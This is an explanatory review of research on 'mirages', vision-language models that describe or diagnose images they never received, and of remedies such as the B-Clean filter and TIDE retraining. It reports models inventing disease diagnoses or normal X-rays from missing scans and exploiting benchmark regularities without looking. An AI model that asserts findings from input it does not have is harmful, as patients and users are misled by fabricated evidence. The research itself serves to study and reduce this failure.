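OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and measured how often a model still attempted an answer. The results depended on how strictly the prompt specified the answer's format.

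| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

A model told to "only output an integer" cannot report a missing chart without breaking the instruction. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over declining to answer. This explains part of the increase in answers given without the image, but GPT-5.2 still answered more often than its predecessor under lenient rules that allowed it to decline.

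The safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) don't discuss a missing-image test. A limited search in October 2026, which did not cover the later system cards, found no Phantom-0 rates for four models of late 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. It also found no formal rebuttal of the Stanford paper.

### Diagnoses from scans that don't exist

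Asadi and colleagues also examined what mirages contain. They asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe an image of a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray or a pathology slide and give a final diagnosis, repeating each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diseases combined were much more frequent than either. They included heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers that would call for urgent action.

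The prompt probably contributed to this. It falsely stated that one image was attached, referred to "my" scan and demanded a diagnosis. People who write such requests are more likely to be ill than people chosen at random, and a model's training text discusses abnormal scans more than normal ones. Favouring disease could therefore be a reasonable guess about the person asking, and the experiment had no comparison group of real patients to show whether the model favoured it too strongly. The experiment also covered only one model. On Phantom-0, GPT-5 invented a normal chest X-ray with clear lungs.

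This error can still harm patients. If a photograph of a mole fails to upload and the model reports melanoma, the patient gets a diagnosis based on no evidence. Reporting a normal result for a scan the model never received could be even more dangerous, because the patient would have no reason to come back.

### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues next ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video frames. Their mirage score is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without images. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

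The prompts for this experiment differed from those for Phantom-0. They named the benchmark, referred to an image and, for the multiple-choice tests, told the model to select exactly one option. A one-letter answer to such a prompt isn't a mirage in the sense defined earlier, because it doesn't describe anything. The mirage score measures how well a model does when it has to answer without the image.

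The mirage score also counts lucky guesses. A model that scores 80 percent on yes/no questions with images and guesses at random without them gets a mirage score of 62.5 percent. Lan and colleagues reported that on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a particular object is in an image, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96 percent with the image and 50 percent without it. Its mirage score would be 52 percent, although it did no better than chance without the image.

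To correct for chance, one can compute (a₀ − c)/(a₁ − c), where a₀ is the accuracy without images, a₁ is the accuracy with them, and c is the chance rate. Asadi and colleagues give the necessary counts for three models on MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (general medicine) and MMMU-Pro (university subjects). MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have five options per question, and MMMU-Pro has four.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
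|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
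| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The corrected figures still support the main finding. All nine blind accuracies are well above chance, even on MMMU-Pro, whose makers had tried to remove questions that text-only models could solve. Some of this accuracy comes from legitimate reasoning. For example, a good doctor may be able to answer a medical question from the patient's age, symptoms and blood tests without seeing the scan. Some also comes from familiarity with the benchmarks, since just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy.

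The published counts contradict the paper's stronger claim that, for every model and benchmark, blind accuracy exceeded the extra accuracy gained from the images. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1 percent blind on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points from the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9 percent blind and gained 39.9 points. The counts may come from a different run than the paper's chart.

Gemini-3-Pro had the highest accuracy with images on all three tests and the lowest without them. It may have relied more on the images, or it may have declined to answer more often when they were missing, which would count as a wrong answer.

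### A text-only model at the top of an X-ray benchmark

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out private test, the model outscored every frontier VLM in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 percent.

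The language model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. It must have learned regularities in the questions, such as which wrong options the question writers tended to produce. A score on this benchmark alone therefore can't show that a system reads X-rays.

The comparison with the radiologists is less informative because the super-guesser had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and no radiologist had. The result also doesn't show that the frontier VLMs used the same regularities, since a model without that training may never have learned them. If the VLMs had fully exploited the regularities, they should have matched the super-guesser.

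### Lower scores when told to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23 subject categories, higher in five and the same in two.

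They infer that the model has two modes. In one, it treats the image as missing and reasons cautiously from the visible text. In the other, it proceeds as if there were an image and also exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark. Even if this explanation is wrong, a filter based on explicit guessing will miss some questions that a model can answer without the image.

The explanation is less certain. The added instruction also asked the model to write its reason, and the word "guess" may have led it to reason less. Telling the model that the image was missing but asking it to work out the answer carefully would separate these possibilities. The comparison also used only one model, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism.

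### The B-Clean filter

B-Clean is a proposed remedy. Each candidate model first answers a benchmark without images. The filter then removes every question that at least one model got right, and all the models answer the remaining questions with the images restored. An optional step trains a text-only model on the removed questions and also removes any remaining questions that model can answer. Without the optional step, the filter left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

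Luck would account for much of the removal rate of about three quarters, so the rate doesn't show that three quarters of the questions can be answered without their images. If three models guess independently among five options, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. The filter would therefore delete about half of a benchmark even if every question required its image. It deleted 74 percent of MedXpertQA-MM. With four options, as in MMMU-Pro, luck alone would remove 58 percent, and the filter actually removed 75 percent.

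If many questions were answerable from the text, the models should succeed on the same ones, and the filter should remove fewer questions than it would if their successes were unrelated. At the blind accuracies in the table, the filter would remove 79 percent of MicroVQA if successes were unrelated, and it actually removed 77 percent. One model's blind success on a question therefore barely raised the chance that another model would also answer it blind, so many of the successes were probably lucky or depended on clues that only one model used. The models' successes overlapped more on the other two benchmarks.

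The filter can also lower a model's scores on the cleaned benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent, or 37 correct answers out of 240, while random guessing would average 20 percent, or 48. Bad luck could account for the shortfall, but the filter also makes such low scores likely because it removed every question that GPT-5.1 answered correctly without the image. If the model can't interpret the image in a remaining question and gives the same answer it gave without it, that answer will be wrong.

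For example, suppose a model correctly interprets half of 1,000 images and otherwise gives a fixed guess for each question, which is right one time in five. With images, it gets 500 answers by looking and another 100 by luck, or 60 percent. Without images, it gets 200 right, and the filter deletes those questions. Of the 800 left, it interprets 400 images correctly and guesses wrong on the other 400. Its score falls to 50 percent, even though the questions contained no clues and the model uses images as well as before.

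If the loss of lucky guesses were the only cause, GPT-5.1 would fall from 76 to 68 percent on MMMU-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro from 81 to 75 percent. They fell to 67.1 and 72.8 percent, so lost guesses explain most of both declines. They can't explain the much larger falls on the medical benchmarks. Either the models had relied on the text in those benchmarks or the filter had left the harder questions, and the data don't show which.

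Asadi and colleagues also point out that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places, but after cleaning they were only one or two points apart on some 400 to 500 questions, which is within sampling error. Gemini-3-Pro stayed first throughout.

They warn against treating cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that were not used in the cleaning. A fairer filter would run each model several times without images, shuffle the answer options between runs, and remove only the questions that the model answered correctly more often than chance.

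### Removing most of the image

Lan and colleagues removed the image gradually, by randomly deleting image tokens before they reached the language model. On POPE, deleting 75 percent of the tokens lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points for Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two larger models showed no steady decline, and both scored slightly above their normal level when a quarter of the tokens was missing.

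This resembles the Stanford result but has a different cause. With no image, the seven models in the study scored between 50 and 57 percent on POPE's yes/no questions, which is at or near chance. The text of the questions revealed almost nothing about the answers, so the models did need the image, though very little of it.

One reason is that patches exchange information inside the encoder, so a surviving token can carry traces of its deleted neighbours. Lan and colleagues therefore blacked out parts of the picture before encoding. With three quarters of the area black, accuracy on POPE dropped from 94–98 percent to 76–81 percent. This was a much larger drop than deleting tokens caused, but accuracy was still well above chance.

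They then removed only the object in question from photographs that contained it. Before the removal, the seven models answered "yes" on POPE 93 to 99 percent of the time. The share was 67 to 94 percent when black paint covered the object's exact outline, and 44 to 84 percent when a black rectangle covered it. The outline was an imperfect test because a black patch shaped like a baseball glove still suggests a baseball glove. The rectangle removed that clue but also hid some of the surroundings. In a stricter version, an image generator replaced the object with something unrelated, so the right answer was always "no". Six models still answered "yes" between 27 and 63 percent of the time.

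A model can thus depend on the image and still fail the comparison condition for a check, for example by inferring from a kitchen scene that a kettle is present. When the object was no longer in the image, the models' preference for "yes" over "no" weakened, but often not enough to change the answer. Accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't reveal this failure, because kitchens usually contain the things people ask about.

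Lan and colleagues also offered the models "unknown" as a third answer. With no image, six of the seven never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11 percent of the time. Two of those six could evidently use the option, because when heavy noise covered the picture, Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78 percent of the questions and Qwen3-VL-32B for 81 percent.

### Guessing sizes from words alone

*Ill-Posed by Design* tests models on estimating an object's size in centimetres from one photograph, a task that seems to require an image. Meivar and colleagues assembled 10,482 questions about nine kinds of everyday object from an existing dataset, and 331 questions about objects they had measured with a tape measure in 70 cluttered scenes. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 percent of the true size.

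| System | Cluttered scenes | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| One person, with the images | 39.3% | – |
| ChatGPT 5.5, text only | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with the images | 30.8% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with the images | 30.8% | 38.9% |
| InternVL3.5-241B, with the images | 20.9% | 30.3% |

On the cluttered scenes, ChatGPT 5.5 outscored all 12 open VLMs without being given the images. Its lead over the best two was about 20 questions out of 331, which could be partly luck, and those two beat it on the larger set. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of the image, because ChatGPT is a strong language model and the open models may know less. When Meivar and colleagues removed the images for the open models too, none matched ChatGPT's text-only score on either set.

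A person who looked at the photographs did only slightly better than ChatGPT did without them, because a single photograph doesn't show physical size reliably and most microwaves are about the same height. A model therefore loses little accuracy on a task like this by guessing a typical size.

The open models still used the pictures. When the experimenters showed only a different object from the same scene and asked the same question, accuracy dropped clearly for eight of the 12, by as much as 20.3 points for Qwen3-VL-235B, so those models' estimates depended on which object was visible. Six of the 12 were more accurate when they saw only the correct object than when they saw a random patch of the same area. Bending the geometry of the whole scene had little effect on most models, although perspective is one of the few clues to the size of an unusual object.

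### What image removal can show

A model that answers a question correctly without the image doesn't need the image for that question, but it may still use the image when it has one. Even the reading model in the blue banana example may answer "yellow" when the photograph is missing. Meivar and colleagues make this point about visual tests in general. When several clues independently support the same answer, removing one may leave the answer unchanged even if the model was using that clue. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of models' internal states, likewise treats agreement between the answers with and without the image as only a proxy, because the output alone can't reveal a mirage when an image is present.

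There is also direct evidence that models use images. None of the three models had answered any question in the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro correctly without the picture. With the pictures, they got 67 to 73 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

Asadi and colleagues set similar limits on their work. They claim that current evaluations often can't distinguish visual understanding from effective inference without vision, not that models never use images or that all high benchmark scores are invalid. They suggest that models learn to skip the image because training rewards the right next words however the model arrives at them. They recommend that evaluators routinely remove each kind of input, keep some benchmarks private and report the gain from images instead of accuracy alone. In an interview for Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could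 fabricate*, Asadi described AI models as "very good at interpreting images", but also very good at convincing people. The paper had not yet been peer reviewed at that time.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, drew much broader conclusions from the findings. He called the paper "damning" and read it as support for earlier work by Anh Totti Nguyen, including *Vision Language Models are Blind*. He concluded that jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architect or cartographer, are probably safe until entirely new techniques arrive, and that humanoid home robots can't be trusted.

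Marcus gave particular weight to the model that topped the X-ray benchmark without seeing an X-ray. That result is a serious criticism of the benchmark, but the model was a text-only system trained for the purpose, so its score does not measure how well VLMs see. The high mirage rates do support part of his distrust, since a robot or medical system that describes an image it never received after a camera fails is dangerous even if it sees well at other times. His forecast about jobs would need evidence on how well models perform the visual parts of that work when given the images, which the Stanford study did not measure.

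## Why ordinary training does not require looking

Asadi and colleagues called for controlled training experiments to test their hypothesis that models ignore the image because training rewards only predicting the right next words. Ahmed and colleagues ran some of those experiments and formulated the argument mathematically. Their first premise is that a model can ignore every image and still come close to the lowest possible training loss. Their second is that the training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so training does not determine what the model does when an image is missing or mismatched.

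### What ignoring the image costs

No model can push the next-token loss, the average of −log p(A | Q, V), below H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the recorded answer that remains given both the question and the image. A model that ignores the image does best by giving each answer the probability with which it follows that question in the data. Any other set of probabilities adds a positive KL divergence to the loss. The best image-ignoring model therefore has a loss of H(A | Q), and it falls short of the best model overall by

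H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the information that the image adds about the answer once the model has the question.

Suppose a training set often asks "what colour is the banana?", the answer is "yellow" 95 percent of the time and "green" otherwise, and the photograph always settles it. A model that reads the colour can reach a loss of zero. A model that ignores the photograph has an average loss of

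0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits per answer.

If the two colours were equally common, ignoring the photograph would increase the average training loss by one bit. If only one banana in a thousand had the unusual colour, the increase would be about 0.01 bits.

The image-ignoring model loses 0.07 bits on each yellow banana and 4.3 bits on each green one, so the green bananas, one example in twenty, account for three quarters of the average loss of 0.29 bits. The training signal for using the image is also weak. Suppose a model outputs 95 percent yellow and 5 percent green whatever the photograph shows, and a visual feature separates the two colours. The average gradient towards using that feature is proportional to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.1, compared with 0.5 if the colours were equally common. Ahmed and colleagues add that the language model,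 already trained extensively on text, predicts many answers well from the start, which leaves the visual pathway little to learn from.

However, 0.29 bits is more than zero, and whenever the image adds any information, the model with the lowest loss uses it. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their result shows only that a model with near-minimal loss could ignore the image, not that training produces such a model. Current VLMs clearly don't ignore the image, since several named the colours of recoloured objects with more than 80 percent accuracy.

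### How much the image lowers the loss in practice

*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measured what models gain from images during training by computing the loss on the same text twice, once with the real image and once with a uniform gray one. It mainly tested small models, with 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters, that read raw pixel patches without a pretrained image encoder.

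Between one billion and 40 billion training tokens, one vision-language model's loss on document images fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats per token. Replacing the image with gray never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all the improvement came from better prediction of the language in the questions and answers.

When Ge and colleagues put a pretrained encoder in front of the same language model, the real image lowered the loss by 0.82 nats, or 47 percent, so the documents did contain useful information. Ignoring the image raised the loss by more than a bit per token, far more than in the banana example, yet the encoder-free models kept improving mainly through language. A small penalty is therefore not the whole explanation. Text patterns may also be easier to learn, even where reading the image would eventually lower the loss further.

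This neglect did not persist in larger public models without encoders, which gained 0.53 to 0.76 nats from the arrangement of the same documents, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders. The small models' low figures are also least applicable to the usual VLM, because it starts with a pretrained encoder.

Within an answer, the image mainly helps the model predict a few words. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, made a similar measurement on the training data of LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM, using a blurred image for comparison. In their examples, the image lowered the loss by 3.6 to 6 nats on words such as "white", "lying" and "reading", and by 0.03 nats or less on "a", "of" and "the". Ordinary training weights all these words equally, so a long answer can have a low average loss even if the model guesses its one colour word.

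Lee and Hwang then trained only on the examples and words for which the image helped most. They report better grounding from much less training material, which supports the idea that examples predictable from text alone are part of the problem. However, they took their measurements when only the layer connecting LLaVA's image encoder to its language model had been trained, so some of their low scores may reflect a model that could not yet interpret images well.

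Ahmed and colleagues gave five models the questions from ten benchmarks with and without the images. The average gain in accuracy from the images ranged from one percentage point on MedXpertQA-MM to 77 on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. At least one model was right without the image on 46 percent of the questions, but luck accounts for much of that figure. On the multiple-choice questions the share was 61 percent, and if five models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 70 percent. The 17.5 percent for open-ended questions is more informative because random guessing rarely succeeds on them. None of these figures measures I(A; V | Q) in the models' training data, so the size of the penalty in real training remains unknown.

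### Captions that mention things the image does not show

The argument so far assumes that the recorded answers are correct for their images. Lee and Hwang, citing earlier work, describe multimodal datasets as noisy. Text-only language models generated many of the examples, and some captions are misleading or irrelevant to their images.

Such captions do more harm than answers that can be predicted from the text alone. Suppose 30 percent of the captions for photographs of a banana on a plate mention a knife, although none of the photographs shows one and nothing visible indicates which captions will mention it. The model with the lowest possible loss would mention a knife for 30 percent of such photographs. It would hallucinate even though it used the image as fully as the data allow. A model that looked for the knife, found none and left it out would have a higher loss. Truthful captions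 can have the same effect if they name the photographer or describe what happened just after the picture was taken.

In the banana-colour example, training weakly rewards looking. Here, it penalises the model for withholding an unsupported claim, although the consequence condition for a check requires the model to withhold such claims. It is unclear how much this contributes to hallucination, because Lee and Hwang take the point from others and do not test it separately. A direct test would remove unsupported statements from a set of captions, retrain the model on the edited captions and count the objects it invents.

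### Inputs that training leaves out

A model could read every training image perfectly and still produce mirages. The training loss is an average over the training examples. If every question in those examples is paired with the right image, the loss does not depend on how the model responds to a blank image or another patient's X-ray. Two models that behave identically on the training examples have the same loss, even if one declines to answer when the image is missing and the other invents a fracture.

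This much follows from the definition of the loss. The next step is a supposition. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training makes likely for the question:

p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q),

where the sum runs over possible images v and p̂(v | q) is the model's implicit estimate of how likely each one is. If a single image dominates the sum, the model answers as if that image were in front of it. They call this imputation. Asked about a banana with no photograph, a model trained on the data above would answer "yellow" with 95 percent probability.

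When p̂(v | q) matches the training data, the sum equals p(a | q), the frequency of each answer given the question alone. A model that relied only on text statistics, with no imagined picture, would therefore give the same answers with the same probabilities, so we can't tell from short answers which process produced them. *Mirage Probes* proposes both processes, under the names "spurious internal images" and "textual biases". Ahmed and colleagues correctly reply that ordinary training penalises neither, but this doesn't settle which one occurs.

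Imputation could also explain why the scans that Gemini-3-Pro invented showed disease too often. Images enter datasets because they show something noteworthy, so a question about a scan is likely to accompany an abnormal image. The wide spread of those diagnoses fits an average over many images better than a single dominant image. But people who ask about their scans are often ill, which would produce a similar spread.

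It is safer to say that training examples with a missing or wrong image are rare than that they never occur. Ahmed and colleagues themselves cite VizWiz, a dataset that includes unanswerable visual questions, and LRV-Instruction, which adds questions about absent objects. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their full training data, so the claim is hard to check for those models. The open models in the study recognised some invalid images before any retraining.

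### Retraining models to decline

If missing examples cause mirages, supplying those examples should help. Ahmed and colleagues built TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), a two-stage training method.

The contrast stage gives the model a question and five candidate images or sets of images. One is correct, one is a wrong image from the same domain, one is a wrong image from another domain, and two belong to other questions. Training raises the similarity between the model's internal representations of the question and the correct image, relative to the question's similarity to the other four. It adjusts only the projector between the encoder and the language model.

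The declining stage then presents each question in four ways:

- with its own image, where the target is the normal answer;
- with a black image, where the target is a reply that the image is blank;
- with a wrong image from the same domain, such as another patient's chest X-ray, where the target is a reply that the image does not show what the question asks about;
- with a wrong image from another domain, such as a whiteboard for a question about a CT scan, with the same target reply.

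This raises the penalty for ignoring the image. The question is identical in all four cases, so it gives no clue about whether to answer. The correct response is the normal answer a quarter of the time, the "blank" reply a quarter of the time and the "wrong image" reply half the time, so a model that sees only the question has 1.5 bits of uncertainty about which kind of response to give. If the normal answer has the 0.29 bits of uncertainty from the banana example, the penalty is now 1.5 + 0.29/4, or about 1.57 bits per example, more than five times as much as before.

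The training was light. Its 800 steps used only 3,200 of the 12,000 examples made from the 3,000 questions, and the declining stage adjusted small added matrices instead of the whole language model. Ahmed and colleagues then tested the method on 1,000 held-out questions, each paired with its own image and three invalid images.

They ran it in 15 configurations, covering ten open models and repeat runs of three of them with different random seeds. The mirage rate on invalid images fell in every configuration, from a range of 45.0–88.2 percent to 2.9–18.1 percent. The averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four seeds show where the improvement came from.

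| Input | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, other domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The rate of false abstentions varied greatly between seeds. One run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly declined 3.5 percent of valid questions and had a mirage rate of 14.4 percent. Another declined 25.0 percent and had a mirage rate of 5.8 percent. In the worst case, a run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate in the study, 2.9 percent, but declined 44.3 percent of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9 to 35.9 percent.

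Much of this variation reflects how readily the model from each run declines to answer. Both trained replies begin with the same token, so the experimenters could lower that token's score at the start of a reply. This cut false abstention from 29.2 to 10.0 percent, while mirages rose from 6.0 to 10.3 percent, for one seed of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a separate set of development questions. Adjusting the score after training lets a developer choose a balance between the two errors, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

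A simple gate can also achieve a low mirage rate without retraining the model. It blocks the original model's answer when SigLIP, a separate model that scores how well images and text match, gives the image and question a low score. In the development tests, this gate had the same 6.0 percent mirage rate as the trained model and slightly fewer false abstentions, 25.8 percent compared with 29.2 percent. The trained model answered more of the valid questions correctly, 45.4 percent compared with 38.4 percent, because a gate can discard answers but can't improve them. *Detect Before You Leap* also reports a low mirage rate from filtering alone, 7.5 percent of all requests.

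### The ablations as tests of the explanation

Ahmed and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one part of a method to find out what it contributes. They retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different mixtures of examples, using the declining stage alone and 500 development questions.

| Training examples | Mirage, blank | Mirage, same domain | Mirage, other domain | Mirage, all invalid | False abstention |
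|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Valid and same-domain wrong | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 30.9% | 10.8% |
| Valid and other-domain wrong | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 41.1% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| Valid images with unanswerable questions added | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 77.3% | 0.4% |

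Training on valid images alone more than doubled the mirage rate, to 96.4 percent, while accuracy on valid questions rose from 49.0 to 56.2 percent. Ordinary training can thus improve a model's score while making it less likely to flag an invalid image. Part of the rise in the mirage rate probably comes from the very short target answers, since a model that has learned to reply with one word or option letter cannot mention a problem. Instructing the original model to answer directly, without retraining, raised its mirage rate to 89.9 percent.

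Adding blank images to the training data removed mirages on blank images but left the mirage rate on wrong images at 91.6 percent. The model had learned to recognise a black rectangle, which requires no comparison between the question and the picture. Training on wrong images from the same domain also worked well for wrong images from other domains, but training on images from other domains worked less well for those from the same domain. Choosing these images carefully made little difference. When random training images replaced both kinds, the overall mirage rate was 5.8 percent.

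The row with unanswerable questions reports a test of whether the model only needed practice in declining. Three quarters of the training examples paired a valid image with a question that no still image could answer, such as when someone took the photograph, and the target was the same refusal used for wrong images. Mirages stayed at 77.3 percent, and two repeat runs gave similar results. These refusals depended on the question, so the model could learn from the text alone when to decline, again reducing its training loss without looking at the image. In the four-way training, only the image separates the cases that call for an answer from those that call for a refusal.

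The negative examples in LRV-Instruction correct a false assumption about a valid image, such as the presence of an object that isn't there. Training on the same amount of this data left the mirage rate at 73.9 percent, so practice in rejecting one false detail evidently did not teach the model to reject an entire image.

These ablations are good evidence that examples with invalid images cause the reduction. They don't show that the lack of such examples caused the original mirages, because a fix can work without reversing the cause. Showing that would require training two VLMs from the start on the same data, except that one would also see a small share of missing and wrong images.

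### What the contrast stage adds

Ahmed and colleagues also prove a theorem about a loss that contrasts the correct image with wrong ones. Each candidate image v has an evidence advantage, log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, blank), which measures how much more probable the recorded answer is with that image than with a blank one. The loss is low when the correct image has the highest advantage. A model that ignores images gives all K candidates the same score, so it can pick the correct one only by chance, and its loss is log K. By the theorem, if images carry any information about the answers, a model that ignores them cannot minimise both the ordinary loss and the contrast loss.

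That guarantee adds less than it seems to, because the earlier result already shows that an image-ignoring model fails to minimise the ordinary loss whenever images carry information. Adding the contrastive loss can only widen that model's gap from the minimum, and another part of the theorem limits the increase: no model can improve on log K by more than I(A; V | Q). With equal weights on the two losses, the extra loss from ignoring the image in the banana example would rise from 0.29 bits to at most 0.57.

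The contrast stage that Ahmed and colleagues ran also differs from the one in the theorem. It compares images with the question and never uses the answer, and they state that the proof does not cover it. In an earlier experiment, they trained one model with the theorem's contrast. According to a judge that saw only the responses, the mirage rate was 71.8 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for the original model. The blank image's term is the same for every candidate and cancels out of the loss, so this training never teaches the model what to do with a blank image.

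The practical version without the declining stage did not remove mirages either. According to the main automatic judge, the mirage rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 45.0 percent to 72.6 percent. Human labels on a sample of development answers suggest no such rise, with an estimated rate of 39.4 percent before the contrast stage and 34.8 percent after it. The results differ partly because the contrast stage produced some garbled answers, which the judge could count as mirages but the human labelers did not.

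The contrast stage may contribute little even when combined with the declining stage. For one seed of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate on the development questions was 6.0 percent with both stages and 6.1 percent with the declining stage alone. Ahmed and colleagues did not run the declining stage alone on the other models, so the contrast stage might matter more for some of them.

### Wrong images of the right kind

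After training, the models still made the most mistakes on wrong images from the same domain in all 15 configurations. A model can reject a black rectangle without processing the question, and it can reject a whiteboard by detecting that the question is about a scan. To reject another patient's chest X-ray, it has to determine whether the image shows the specific thing in the question, which is what verifying a claim requires. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still failed to do this on about a quarter of such images.

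Training did generalise in other ways. Ahmed and colleagues removed each of the ten domains from the training data in turn, and the mirage rate on the missing domain averaged 9.0 percent, close to the 8.5 percent of models trained on all ten. On MMStar, an outside benchmark for which they made invalid images differently, the mirage rate fell from 38.0 to 5.2 percent with almost no change in accuracy. They also blurred valid images and tested one adapter trained with the declining stage alone, which had never trained on blurred images. It declined 22.2 percent of the time without blur and 74.8 percent with heavy blur. Its accuracy fell from 50.6 to 14.8 percent as blur increased, so many of those refusals were probably sensible.

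The exact rates are less certain than the direction of the change. Two people labelled 420 development responses, and a third settled their disagreements. The automatic judge's agreement with these labels had a kappa of 0.628, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge caught nearly all the mirages that people identified, but only about 60 percent of the responses it flagged were mirages by the human labels, so it overestimates the rates both before and after training. By the human labels, the full method lowered the mirage rate from 39.4 to 11.8 percent in one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

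Most of the models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, seven of the ten were trained only once, and nearly all the ablations used one model. Larger Qwen2.5-VL models started with lower mirage rates (38.6 percent at 32 billion parameters and 28.1 percent at 72 billion), and training brought both to about 10 percent. The study didn't retrain any commercial frontier model.

### Shortcuts and missing examples

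Asadi and colleagues' hypothesis concerns what a model learns to do with the images it gets, and I(A; V | Q) measures how little the model loses by ignoring them. The gap in the training data is a separate cause, and it would lead to mirages even in a model that took no shortcuts.

If shortcuts were the whole explanation, a model that produces mirages should also read real images badly, but many frontier models read them well. The gap in the training data better explains how a model can do both. It also fits the finding that GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess without an image than when the image was silently missing, since only the silent case resembles ordinary training examples. That finding has other possible explanations.

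TIDE provides some evidence that a model can learn to decline invalid images without relying more on valid ones. Training sharply reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate on invalid images, but barely changed its score on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image when the image is valid. The model scored 56.2 percent before training and 56.7 percent afterwards, a difference well within sampling error.

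## How models weigh the image against text and expectation

A VLM can contradict a clear, relevant image because general knowledge or text in the prompt favours a different answer. Recolouring everyday objects barely lowered accuracy in the experiments described earlier, but models do much worse when the unexpected feature is a detail, such as a third leg on a chicken.

### Animals with an extra leg

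In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of 91 kinds of animal and made similar small changes to logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar images. The wording of their questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", did not suggest a wrong answer. Five models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified and counted everything in the unaltered images, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was far lower.

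| Altered images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Birds with three legs | 1.0% |
| Mammals with five legs | 2.5% |
| Car logos | 0.4% |
| Shoe logos | 17.6% |
| All seven subjects | 17.1% |

About 76 percent of the answers matched what common knowledge would suggest, such as two legs for a bird. Bad counting alone would have spread the errors over more numbers. But a model that can't count legs might also guess the usual number, so this figure doesn't show whether expectation overrode good visual evidence or filled in for poor evidence.

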